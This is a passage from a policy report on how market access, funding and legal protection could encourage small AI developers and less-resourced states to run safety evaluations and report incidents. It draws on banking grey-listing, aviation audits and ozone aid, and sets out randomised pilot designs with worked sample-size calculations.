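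A newer estimate is much lower. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the loss of banking and capital inflows at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, that is $130 million to $260 million, compared with $760 million on the IMF paper's figure. The estimates differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to exclude what banks and investors had done in anticipation of the listing.

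They also found that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because foreign banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This makes listing a clumsy incentive, since a country that completes its action plan still doesn't recover the full loss.

Other researchers doubt that listing causes any general loss. Morse found a large fall in bank lending, but *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) traced that result to a sample with only ten listed countries and found that it disappeared in the full sample. Banks have many other lists and can buy risk ratings of individual customers. If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, governments may have changed their laws because they feared a loss that seldom came. That fear can work for a while, but perhaps not after governments learn that the loss is rare.

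### Laws without enforcement

Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, reports that 96% of states largely or fully comply with the FATF's instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet in field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and banks in rich countries were among the worst. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results concern financial pressure and do not show that listing reduces crime.

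Poor countries bear most of the burden. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) found that the lists fell mostly on the Global South, and Lagarda and Verastegui found the financial losses concentrated in emerging and developing economies. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) identified a country's wealth and size as the main influences on compliance. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny suggest that the fixed costs of compliance may be too high for small or poor states. The same would be true of the fixed costs of an AI evaluation unit.

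The harm can extend well beyond the officials who neglected the rules. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, studied bank regulations that large economies adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. The regulations unintentionally made it harder for exporters in weaker economies to get trade finance, and exports fell.

In October 2024 the FATF changed which countries it considers for listing. It now gives priority to its own members, most high-income countries, and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion in assets. It leaves out countries the UN classes as least developed unless they pose a significant risk, and gives those it does review two years to improve instead of one. The round of evaluations that began in late 2025 and will last almost six years puts more weight on whether laws work in practice.

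These changes spare many of the states least able to comply, but they also remove a reason for those states to try. If the least developed countries keep improving with aid alone, the threat of losing market access probably added little, but if their progress stalls, the threat may have mattered more than its critics think.

### Which markets could require AI testing

Using this approach for AI would require a market that developers want to enter and that someone can bar them from. Five candidate markets differ in who controls access and how easily a small developer could do without it.

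| Access | Who controls it | Tied to evaluation or reporting now? | How a small developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contracts | Ministries, hospitals, schools | In places; US federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it | Sell only to private customers |
| Large regulated markets | Lawmakers and regulators, notably in the EU | Yes for the largest models; the EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply | Stay out of high-risk uses or block users there |
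| Cloud computing and chips | A few companies, and governments through export licences | Not generally; the usual concerns are who the customer is and how it will use them | Use a smaller provider or a consumer graphics card |
| Model-hosting platforms | Companies such as Hugging Face and GitHub | Not generally; platforms encourage documentation but do not require safety tests | Publish the model elsewhere |
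| Insurance | Insurers, and customers who insist on cover | Sometimes; a few specialist insurers test systems first | Go without insurance |

Public contracts look the most useful for less-resourced developers. A health ministry can require a test of the doses a chatbot recommends, and a developer whose main customers are public clinics cannot easily sell elsewhere. The ministry could copy the FAA by refusing new contracts until the developer passes, while letting existing ones continue. Patients would then keep a service they rely on, unless the test revealed an immediate danger.

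The EU's market is far larger, but its rules don't apply to much of what small developers do. A company that fine-tunes a model for shopkeepers in Ghana may have no European customers to lose. The rules will have more influence on developers that hope to sell in the EU later, or whose customers do.

Control over computing power works better for frontier laboratories than for small developers. Small developers may need only a few hours on rented chips, so a cloud company would have to check thousands of ordinary customers to find the few who should be testing their models. A hosting platform could more easily check models when developers upload them. It could rank untested models lower in search results instead of removing them, so their developers would lose users but research could continue. But a platform that demanded too much would lose models to its competitors, and developers could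 easily invent the test scores they upload.

Insurance matters only if someone requires it. A hospital could require its suppliers to have cover, and the insurer could require a test of the system. The insurer would then have a direct interest in the quality of the test, because it pays when the system fails. But insurers might also refuse to cover small developers with no track record, which would shut them out of the market whatever their test results.

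A contract could also require the developer to report incidents within a set time, if it lets the buyer check the logs for unreported incidents. The buyer should exclude developers that hide incidents but not those that report them, because punishing developers for reporting would discourage it. The FAA protects pilots who report their mistakes for the same reason.

### What a state could lose

Access to foreign markets mattered to Thailand because it wanted its airlines to fly abroad, but most less-resourced states buy far more AI than they sell. A country that exports no AI would lose nothing if Europe closed its AI market to it. To put pressure on its government, other countries would have to restrict its supply of chips, models or aid, which would harm hospitals and schools because of a ministry's failure. Withholding testing tools would also make it harder for the country to evaluate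 AI safety.

Offering a state new access may therefore work better than threatening to remove the access it already has. The EU's AI Act allows testing bodies outside the EU to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. If Kenya had such an agreement, its developers could get approval for the European market from a Kenyan assessor, perhaps for much less than a European one would charge. The government would have a reason to build a competent testing body, and to keep it competent because the EU could suspend the agreement. States with no developers ready to export would gain little and would still depend on aid and capacity building.

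### When the weakest leave the market

The threat of losing market access can lead a developer to test its systems or to leave that market. In the earlier example, an evaluation and an unprotected duty to report faults cost a small developer $81,000 more than it gained. If public buyers require both, a developer that earns less than $81,000 from them would do better to stop selling to them.

The table applies the earlier figures to three developers that would earn $10,000, $50,000 and $200,000 a year from public customers before these costs. Each developer saves $40,000 through expert help and $36,000 through legal protection.

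| What the buyer offers besides the contract | Net cost of qualifying | Developers that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $81,000 | Only the $200,000 one |
| Legal protection | $45,000 | The $50,000 and $200,000 ones |
| Expert help | $41,000 | The $50,000 and $200,000 ones |
| Expert help and legal protection | $5,000 | All three |

A buyer that offers nothing besides the contract would end up with one supplier, which could then raise its prices. The other suppliers might close, or sell the same untested chatbot to private clinics that don't ask about testing. Patients there would be no safer, and the health ministry would no longer hear about the faults. Banking may have a similar problem. Kida and Paetzold found signs that some of the money missing from official flows after grey-listing had moved to informal channels, though the amount was small and most of the fall seemed genuine.

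Some market exits are desirable. If a developer can't afford to find out whether its chatbot recommends overdoses, patients may be better off without it, even when the alternative is an overworked nurse with a reference book. The case for excluding a tool that translates appointment letters is weaker. A buyer can limit the loss of useful tools by requiring expensive tests only where failure could seriously hurt someone, and by offering developers help several months before the requirement begins.

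### Who sets the standard

Small states may also suspect that an AI audit would protect large companies' sales. The countries most able to write the tests, and to close markets to anyone who fails them, are home to the companies that sell the most advanced models. If a test costs $500,000, a large American or Chinese company can easily afford it, while a Kenyan competitor may have to withdraw. A buyer could then exclude the competitor for reasons that look technical but have little to do with safety.

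Banking gives some grounds for this suspicion. Morse calls the FATF "a very unequal system", because a small club makes rules and presses the rest of the world to follow them. Banks in the club's rich member countries also did badly in the screening experiments. Aviation is fairer in one respect. The United States and Europe both make airliners and can close their markets, but the FAA judges other countries by standards that those countries helped to adopt through ICAO. ICAO's public list of safety concerns also includes Russia, a large aircraft maker.

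Supporters of market pressure can reply that a fault is just as dangerous when a competitor's government discovers it. Patients in Nairobi have more to gain from a good test than the companies that sell there. But this argument justifies the test only if the test measures a risk those patients face and applies to every supplier, including the largest.

AI has no counterpart to ICAO's standards, which almost every state has had a chance to shape. The network of AI safety institutes has far too few members to produce one. Until a broader body exists, a group of poorer states could write a short common test for the systems their own hospitals and schools buy, and refuse contracts to any company whose system fails. As customers, they would then be setting a standard that foreign companies also had to meet.

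## Applying these results to AI and testing them

Doctors, airlines, vegetable growers and environment ministries responded to incentives in circumstances that AI developers may not share. Five conditions seem to have helped: the task stayed the same for years, someone could measure the outcome, the cost had a limit, an independent body checked the results, and those who did not take part lost something. The programmes are too few and too different to show how much each condition mattered, but several failures are easy to trace to a missing condition.

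| Condition | Earlier experience | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stable task | Poorer countries had about 20 years to replace one group of chemicals, CFCs | Not for tests of dangerous capabilities; largely for narrow tests, such as whether a chatbot gives correct doses |
| A measurable outcome | Air samples revealed unreported CFC-11 | Partly; an outsider can confirm that a test took place but cannot count the harm it prevented |
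| A bounded cost | The ozone fund paid once for a factory's machines; Kenyan growers faced audit bills every year, and many left | Yes for one evaluation; retesting, monitoring and staff cost money every year |
| An independent check | Pharmacists in Zhengzhou compared reports with patients' charts; Gavi at first paid on governments' own counts | Only where the checker can see the logs and use the model |
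| A loss from staying outside | Thai airlines could not add American routes; a poor epidemic-preparedness score brought no penalty | Rarely for small developers, unless their customers require tests |

A small developer testing a narrow product comes closer to meeting these conditions than a laboratory testing a frontier model. An expert can write the questions once, the funder can cap the price, and an outsider can repeat the test. The remaining condition is usually unmet because the developer loses nothing by not testing, but a health ministry could change that through its purchasing rules. Incident reporting meets the conditions less well because nobody knows how many incidents there were to report.

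### How AI differs from ozone, vaccines and aviation

A foam factory that replaced its equipment in 1995 still complied with the CFC rules in 2005, but AI tests go out of date much sooner. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would be 6 to 23 times as long after an 18-month grant, so a test that was hard at the start could be useless by the end. A funder would do better to specify the risk in the contract and let an expert choose an up-to-date test.

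Tests of narrow harms stay useful longer. The correct dose of a common painkiller rarely changes, so a clinic can ask next year's chatbot the same questions. It needs to ask them again because the chatbot's underlying model may have changed.

Published benchmarks may also be less useful than funders expect. The safety-benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) lacked feedback on whether anyone used their benchmarks, and they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but wasn't sure whether other developers had used it.

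The ease of copying a model matters even more for policy, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Even if a government persuaded every domestic developer to test, untested versions would still come in from abroad. Incentives may therefore work better on the companies and clinics that use a copy than on whoever released the original. But a good test or repair can also spread as easily as the model did.

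Definitions of an AI incident vary more than definitions of a vaccination or a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country has 100 AI events in a year: 3 serious injuries, 17 financial losses and 80 near misses. It has 3, 20 or 100 incidents to report, depending on the definition. A funder that compares two states, or one state over time, has to settle on one definition first.

Governments also compete in AI far more than they did over refrigerants. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Either country may think that a detailed failure report would help its rival, and a modest payment won't change that. Rival countries do share aviation safety information, but a report about a misread chart reveals little about how to build a better aircraft. Most less-resourced states are not in this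 race and have fewer secrets to protect, but they depend on suppliers in the competing countries, which may refuse to hand over the logs an investigator needs.

### What researchers have tested so far

The UN panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, ranging from laws to voluntary company commitments, and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. UN News (2026) described governance frameworks as "rarely tested to see whether they actually work".

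No well-known controlled study has tested an incentive for AI safety evaluation or incident reporting, although a government may have evaluated a grant scheme without attracting much notice. The closest experiments concern software security.

*Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) studied 84 software engineering students in 14 teams at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Some teams earned bonus points if automated scanners found fewer security problems per line of code than in the previous round. The other teams were graded the same way but without the bonus. The teams offered the bonus had significantly fewer problems per line by the end (p = 0.034), and they did not achieve this by padding their programs, since the amount of code grew similarly in both groups. But the same scanners determined the bonus and measured the result, so the students may have learned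 to pass the scans without making their code more secure. A study of 14 student teams is also weak evidence of how companies with products to sell would respond.

A larger study, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), examined Google's rewards for outsiders who find security flaws. In July 2024 Google raised its top rewards by up to 200%, while two of its other reward programmes kept their old rates. The number of flaws confirmed each month rose by about 13, or 37%, but even with 957 flaws to analyse, the study could not establish that the higher rewards caused this overall increase. The evidence was stronger for the most valuable flaws, which became more common as experienced researchers shifted their attention to them and a few very productive newcomers joined. This is consistent with the findings from Zhengzhou, where a flat fee mostly brought in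 reports of mild reactions. However, most of the study's authors work at Google, and some of the newcomers may have stopped looking for flaws in other companies' products.

Researchers have studied sandboxes more, but they have mostly measured how participating companies fared, which is the wrong outcome for this purpose. Cornelli and colleagues found that companies in the British financial sandbox raised more capital, were more likely to survive and obtained more patents. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, objects that ten years of such evidence shows whether participating companies benefited, but not whether anyone else did. She adds that the participants are unrepresentative, which limits what regulators can learn from them.

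AI sandboxes are too new and too small to fill the gap. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), a report by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, and its partners, describes a trial run with two medical-device companies that lasted about five months. Neither company had test data it could legally use, so no technical testing took place. In Britain, the second phase of the medicines regulator's sandbox produced seven case studies and an independent evaluation, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*. Seven cases can show how a process works but are too few to estimate its effect.

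Randomised trials in AI research usually measure how AI affects people's work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets standards for these trials. Such trials show that software developers will take part in an experiment. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers paid participants $150 an hour. They did not offer a bonus for each completed task because developers might have split tasks to earn more, much as governments inflated their counts for Gavi.

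### Measures that paper adoption cannot easily satisfy

A trial needs outcomes that a developer cannot achieve by writing a policy or opening an office that does nothing. Six measures would be difficult, though not impossible, to game.

| Measure | What the funder counts | How a developer could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible evaluations | Tests that an outsider can rerun with a similar result | Test only an easy risk |
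| Faults fixed after testing | Faults that a retest with new questions no longer finds | Fix the trivial ones |
| Reports per unit of use | Reports per million conversations | File trivial complaints |
| Time to report | Median days from discovery to report | Record a later discovery date |
| Root cause | Share of reports with a cause that an expert can confirm | Investigate only simple cases |
| Lasting practice | A test of the current version, and a working reporting channel, a year after support ends | Prepare for an announced visit |

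The UN panel argues that evaluators should test the whole system, including its tools, users and surroundings, rather than the model alone. For an outsider to reproduce such a test, the developer must therefore save the exact model version, its instructions to the model, the settings, the questions and the answers, as well as the score. The two scores won't match exactly, because a model's answers vary between runs. If a chatbot gave 30 wrong doses in answer to 500 questions and the rerun found 40, chance could explain the difference, but if the rerun found 75, the developer would need to explain it.

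Counting repairs has worked, at least for large companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. For a small developer, the funder should weight each repair by how badly the fault could hurt someone.

The last measure requires the longest wait, and funders often stop evaluating when the money ends. An evaluation of the Israeli children's division that stopped when the lectures did would have missed the later collapse in reporting.

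### When the number of reports rises

A rise in reports can mean that people use a system more, that it fails more often, or that they report more of its failures:

reports = use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

Suppose a medical chatbot has 1 million conversations and 40 incident reports in its first year, then 2 million conversations and 120 reports in its second. Reports have tripled and the rate has risen from 40 to 60 per million conversations, so the product looks more dangerous.

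Suppose that auditors take a sample of incidents from clinics' complaint files and check how many the developer had reported. If the share was 20% in the first year and 40% in the second, the estimated number of incidents rose from 200 to 300, but the rate fell from 200 to 150 per million conversations. The product became safer while its reporting improved. If the share had stayed at 20%, the estimate for the second year would be 600 incidents, or 300 per million, and the alarm would be justified.

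A funder without such a sample can look at which kinds of reports increased. Deaths and hospital admissions are hard to hide, so if they stay level relative to use while reports of near misses multiply, the increase more likely reflects better reporting than more harm. Shorter reporting delays and reports from clinics that had never sent any also suggest better reporting. If serious injuries rise as fast as other reports, the system is probably doing more harm.

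### A pilot with small developers

A funder could recruit 400 developers that have a product in use but no dedicated safety staff, then randomly assign 100 to each of four groups. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which an evaluation costs $60,000 and brings the developer $20,000 of private benefit.

| Group | What each developer gets | Shortfall in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|
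| No support | Only the address of a reporting desk | $40,000 |
| Technical help | An expert and shared test questions | $41,000 |
| Help plus payment | The same help, and $36,000 once an outsider has reproduced the test | $5,000 |
| Help plus legal protection | The same help, and protection for the faults it reports | $5,000 |

Developers that accept help must agree to report serious faults. In the example, the expected loss from reporting cancels the benefit of the help. Real developers may worry much less about disclosure, and the second group would show whether they do. The payment equals the value of protection in the example, so if protection persuades more developers than the payment does, developers fear exposure more than the example assumes.

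The main outcome would be whether a developer completes a reproducible evaluation within a year. The people judging the evaluations should not know which group each developer belongs to. They should count developers that drop out as not having adopted evaluation, since otherwise a group could look successful because its least interested members had left. The funder would check again a year after support ends, and could then offer help to the group that had received none. It should warn everyone immediately about a dangerous fault, even if the warning makes the groups harder to compare.

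Nobody knows how many small developers would evaluate without support. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a figure of 9% for small firms that actively monitor the AI systems they use. Monitoring is a different activity, but 10% is a reasonable starting guess. If the funder hopes to raise adoption from 10% (p₁) to 25% (p₂), the number of developers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

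n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 97

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless programme would appear to have an effect in one trial in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. A slightly more conservative version of the formula gives 100.

That sample size is enough to show whether support works, but not to measure the effect precisely. If 10 developers in one group and 25 in another completed an evaluation, the true difference could plausibly be between 5 and 25 percentage points. The funder's estimate of the cost per additional adopter would be just as uncertain. The pilot compares three kinds of support with none, and using a stricter significance level to account for this would raise the requirement to about 130 developers per group.

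Comparing one kind of support with another is much harder. If technical help alone led to 25% adoption and help plus payment led to 35%, the funder would need about 330 developers in each group to detect the difference reliably. A funder already convinced that technical help works could drop the group without support and use the money to enlarge the other groups.

Reporting is even harder to study because serious faults are rare. If 25 developers in a group run an evaluation and one in five finds a serious fault, the funder has only five faults to follow. The funder could learn whether legal protection leads more developers to test, but it would learn very little about whether that protection leads them to report. Including near misses would give the funder more cases.

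Developers may also share what they receive. If a supported developer posts its test questions online, developers in the unsupported group can use them, and the programme will look less effective than it is. To limit this, the funder could assign whole clusters, such as developers that build on the same model and use the same forum, to one group. Developers in a cluster tend to behave alike, so this design needs more developers. With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.05 between members, it needs 20% more, or about 120 per group.

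Finding 400 willing developers could be the biggest obstacle. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), from the National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, reports that at least ten US states created sandboxes for financial technology and that several US programmes had admitted nobody by late 2021. Recruiting in several countries would help only if the entry rules were simple. Allen describes an international sandbox trial in which companies had to qualify separately in each country where they wanted to operate. Of 38 applications, nine passed and two reached live testing.

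### What a regulator can randomise

A regulator can use a lottery to decide who gets free help or a place in a sandbox, and when. It can also choose at random whom to inspect, as California's workplace safety regulator did. Lotteries are easy to introduce in oversubscribed programmes. AI Airlock had 36 applications for 4 places in its pilot phase and 51 for 7 in the next, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). If enough applicants were eligible, a lottery would have created a fair comparison group at almost no cost. Eleven winners across both phases would be too few for firm conclusions, but several regulators could pool their results.

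Most EU governments still have time to plan this. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a national AI sandbox running in May, when a provisional agreement moved the deadline for having one from August 2026 to August 2027. According to the German report, authorities must avoid giving selected companies an unjustified competitive advantage. A lottery gives each eligible applicant the same chance, though the losers may still complain that a competitor received public money.

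Legal protection is the hardest part to randomise. A regulator may be able to waive fines, as in the EU's sandboxes, but it cannot take away an injured patient's right to sue a chatbot's developer because the developer was randomly assigned protection. It also cannot exempt the group without support from safety duties that already apply.

The pilot could therefore test confidentiality and relief from fines, which may be too little to persuade developers to report. Or the funder could buy insurance that pays claims arising from faults the developer reports. Patients would keep their compensation, and the trial would show whether fear of lawsuits keeps developers from reporting. It would show less about how they would respond to a change in the law, because they may trust an insurance policy more than an untested statute.

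### A staggered start for states

A trial with 100 states in each group is impossible, and a government is unlikely to agree to be permanently in the group that gets no support. A funder can instead promise support to every participating state and draw lots for the starting dates. With 12 states, three could start every six months. Evaluators can then compare states that have started with those still waiting, and compare each state's results before and after its support begins.

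The funder would send each state the same number of disguised test reports and check a sample of real incidents, both before the first group starts and every six months afterwards. Suppose the first three states go from handling 20% of the test reports correctly to 60%, while the nine waiting states go from 20% to 30%. Something other than the support, perhaps a well-publicised AI failure, improved handling everywhere by about 10 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the support is the other 30 points of the first group's 40-point gain.

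The funder can judge whether chance could explain the overall result by comparing it with the results of other possible lottery draws. The lottery could have divided the 12 states evenly among the four starting dates in 369,600 ways. A computer can recalculate the effect for each one, as if the states had started on those dates instead. If fewer than 5% of these draws give an effect as large as the real one, luck in the draw is an unlikely explanation.

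A comparison of twelve states can detect a large effect but will probably miss a small one. States that are waiting may hire staff early because they know money is coming, or put off hiring until it arrives, and either would distort the comparison. Their officials may also learn from neighbours that started first, which is good for the region but makes the support look less effective than it is. The last states would wait 18 months, by which time the funder might need to replace some of its AI tests. The disguised incident reports would go out of date more slowly, since officials have to handle a report of a wrong dose in much the same way whichever model produced the advice.
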